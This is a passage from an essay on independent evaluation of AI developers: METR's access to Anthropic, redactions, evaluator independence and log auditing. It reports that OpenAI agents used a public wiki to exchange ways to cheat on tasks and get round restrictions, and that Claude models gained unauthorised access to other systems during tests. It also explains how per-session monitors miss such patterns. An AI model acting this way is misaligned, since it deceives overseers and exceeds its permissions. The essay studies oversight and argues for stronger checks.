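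Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and after its comments the reviewers made only minor changes, which did not affect their conclusions. That counts in Anthropic's favour, because the review is quite critical. But a veto makes publication selective, much as the labels in the insurer's review log are selective. Readers see only the reviews the company allowed, and might not know if it had stopped another.

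### When the conclusion is right and the evidence is not

In its work on Anthropic, METR has repeatedly agreed with a rating while criticising the case for it. In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined the company's February claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, question framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also noticed that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

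METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A reviewer who could only check the report's accuracy could have criticized the report but not judged whether its conclusion was true.

More access does not always lead to more criticism. Anthropic shared an unredacted report and other materials for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), and METR found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. The findings in May and October therefore don't seem to come from an evaluator that objects to everything.

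### Evaluators with access like an employee's

In mid-October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It reasoned that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it would let evaluators see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

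The new terms also let METR tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material, although readers still cannot see that material. Under the old terms, METR could mention redactions only if Anthropic allowed it.

METR published the first results in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR based this view on a private version of the risk report and extensive other data that Anthropic had not published.

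A companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

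Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a competitor would want a description of how the company speeds up its research. But outsiders can't tell whether a particular redaction protected a secret or spared the company embarrassment. They also can't easily judge METR's reading of the evidence. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so a second reader might well reach a different conclusion, but the redactions prevent outsiders from assessing the evidence themselves.

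OpenAI has gone less far, signing agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, among them METR and the safety company Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the embedded evaluators with employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

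### Incidents that internal monitoring did not bring to light

Some of the strongest evidence for outside checks comes from incidents rather than reviews. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents. They found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. According to TNW, OpenAI agents had used the site as a message board for about two months to exchange ways to cheat on tasks and get round the company's restrictions. The two researchers had no tip-off and no access to OpenAI's systems.

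They therefore had to infer who was responsible. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and public server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. But anyone can choose such a name, and Microsoft has many other customers. TNW considers the accounts' behaviour more convincing than their names, because they coordinated and created backup pages after moderators started removing their content. A log from OpenAI could have settled the question much faster.

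The incident dated from May, and Reuters reported it on 4 September. OpenAI officials had by then known about it for weeks without making it public. TNW concludes that no automated system caught the activity and contrasts this with OpenAI's decision to spend an extra 20% of computing power on new safety monitoring. That contrast may be unfair if the new monitoring started after the activity had ended. TNW also doesn't explain how OpenAI's officials learned of the incident, so an internal alert may have told them. There is much better evidence that the public heard of the incident only after outsiders found it.

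Such a miss could happen because a monitor checks each session separately. OpenAI's internal monitor, as the company described it in March, read the history of one session at a time. A single session might contain one odd edit to a public page, but the pattern would be obvious to anyone who saw the page. The insurer could miss a pattern in the same way if 40 customers received similar wrong letters, each in a separate trace. A consumer group that collected complaints might notice it first.

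Outside searches can find only conduct that leaves public traces. Nobody could have found a wrongful refusal in the insurer's files by browsing the web, which is one reason to let outsiders read internal transcripts. Anthropic's experience suggests another benefit. In July, the company disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A faulty set-up had connected the models to the internet, although they had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic found the incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts.

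Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed some transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff came across them in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident among them. Before METR had read anything, preparing the records for an outsider had made the company check whether they were complete.

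The fourth incident took place in January, about seven months earlier. A company that kept its records only for the AI Act's six-month minimum might already have deleted the evidence. The Act's logging rules were not in force and would probably not have covered these internal tests, but the delay shows that such failures can go unnoticed for months.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test. A search that detected only half of all such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four (0.5⁴). Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search. Finally, Claude could share a blind spot with the models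 under investigation, which belong to the same family.

Six visiting evaluators could not repeat this by hand. If each read 200 transcripts a day, they would need about 30 working years for the 9.2 million alone. A random sample would not help much either, because it would almost certainly miss four incidents among hundreds of millions of transcripts. The evaluators could do more by testing the search itself. They could add realistic incidents of their own to the transcripts, as the insurer does with seeded claims, and count how many the company finds.

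### Access, secrecy and independence

Evaluators who read transcripts may see private information, and the risk depends on the source. Anthropic's large search covered mostly tests, training environments and logs of agents' work, which presumably contain less personal material than customers' conversations. The claims agent's traces, however, are full of addresses, bank details and medical reports. An auditor could work on the insurer's premises with pseudonymised records, and ask for the original only when a decision depended on a detail the insurer had removed.

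The most important safeguard is that the auditor chooses which records to open, because an insurer that picks 300 traces can pick good ones. The regulator could wait until the insurer has handed over the night's Merkle root, and then draw 300 entry numbers at random. The insurer would have to produce those entries with proofs that they were in the log, and could not alter them first. This exposes little private information, since nobody reads the other entries. The sample cannot include actions that the insurer never logged, so the auditor also needs records from the bank.

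Trade secrets are harder to handle, because an evaluator's conclusions are of little use if nobody can examine the reasons for them. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers may have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but they should not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publication lets competing companies learn from one another's methods and brings in scientists who have less to gain from fast progress. It also lets others judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

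Cotra goes further and doubts that "verification" is the right aim for now. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring the risk. She therefore thinks investigators should produce new evidence instead of checking a company's statements one by one. This fits the experience of METR, which relied heavily on evidence from outside the reports. Her argument applies less well to ordinary deployments, where a claim such as "a person approved every payment above €1,000" is precise enough to check.

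Cotra accepts that confidentiality sets limits. She worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, for which METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. She believed a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she could. The November assessment fell well short of that standard because Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence.

A public authority could reduce the conflict because it can read a company's secrets without publishing them. Under the EU Act, authorities that demand a company's logs must protect its confidential information. Cotra's objection would still partly apply, because the public would have to trust the authority's judgement. But the public would no longer depend on an evaluator given access on the company's terms.

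In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, mainly because of that dependence. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges writes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

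Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. This rule doesn't cover friendships or shared offices. However, METR has published findings that a captured evaluator would probably have softened, including the miscounted survey answer and the doubts about Anthropic's monitoring. METR's record so far gives little reason to think that personal ties have distorted its conclusions, although readers can't see what it might have left out.

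The point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't dismiss its regulator, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. An evaluator whose access depends on the company has some reason to avoid offending it, even if the company never threatens to end that access.

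The insurer could give up some of this control voluntarily. Its regulator could appoint the auditor for a fixed term, and the insurer could pay a set fee regardless of the findings. The contract could let the auditor announce any refusal of access immediately, without the insurer's approval. A supervisor with legal powers would still have an advantage, because it would not depend on a contract that the insurer could decline to renew after a bad report.
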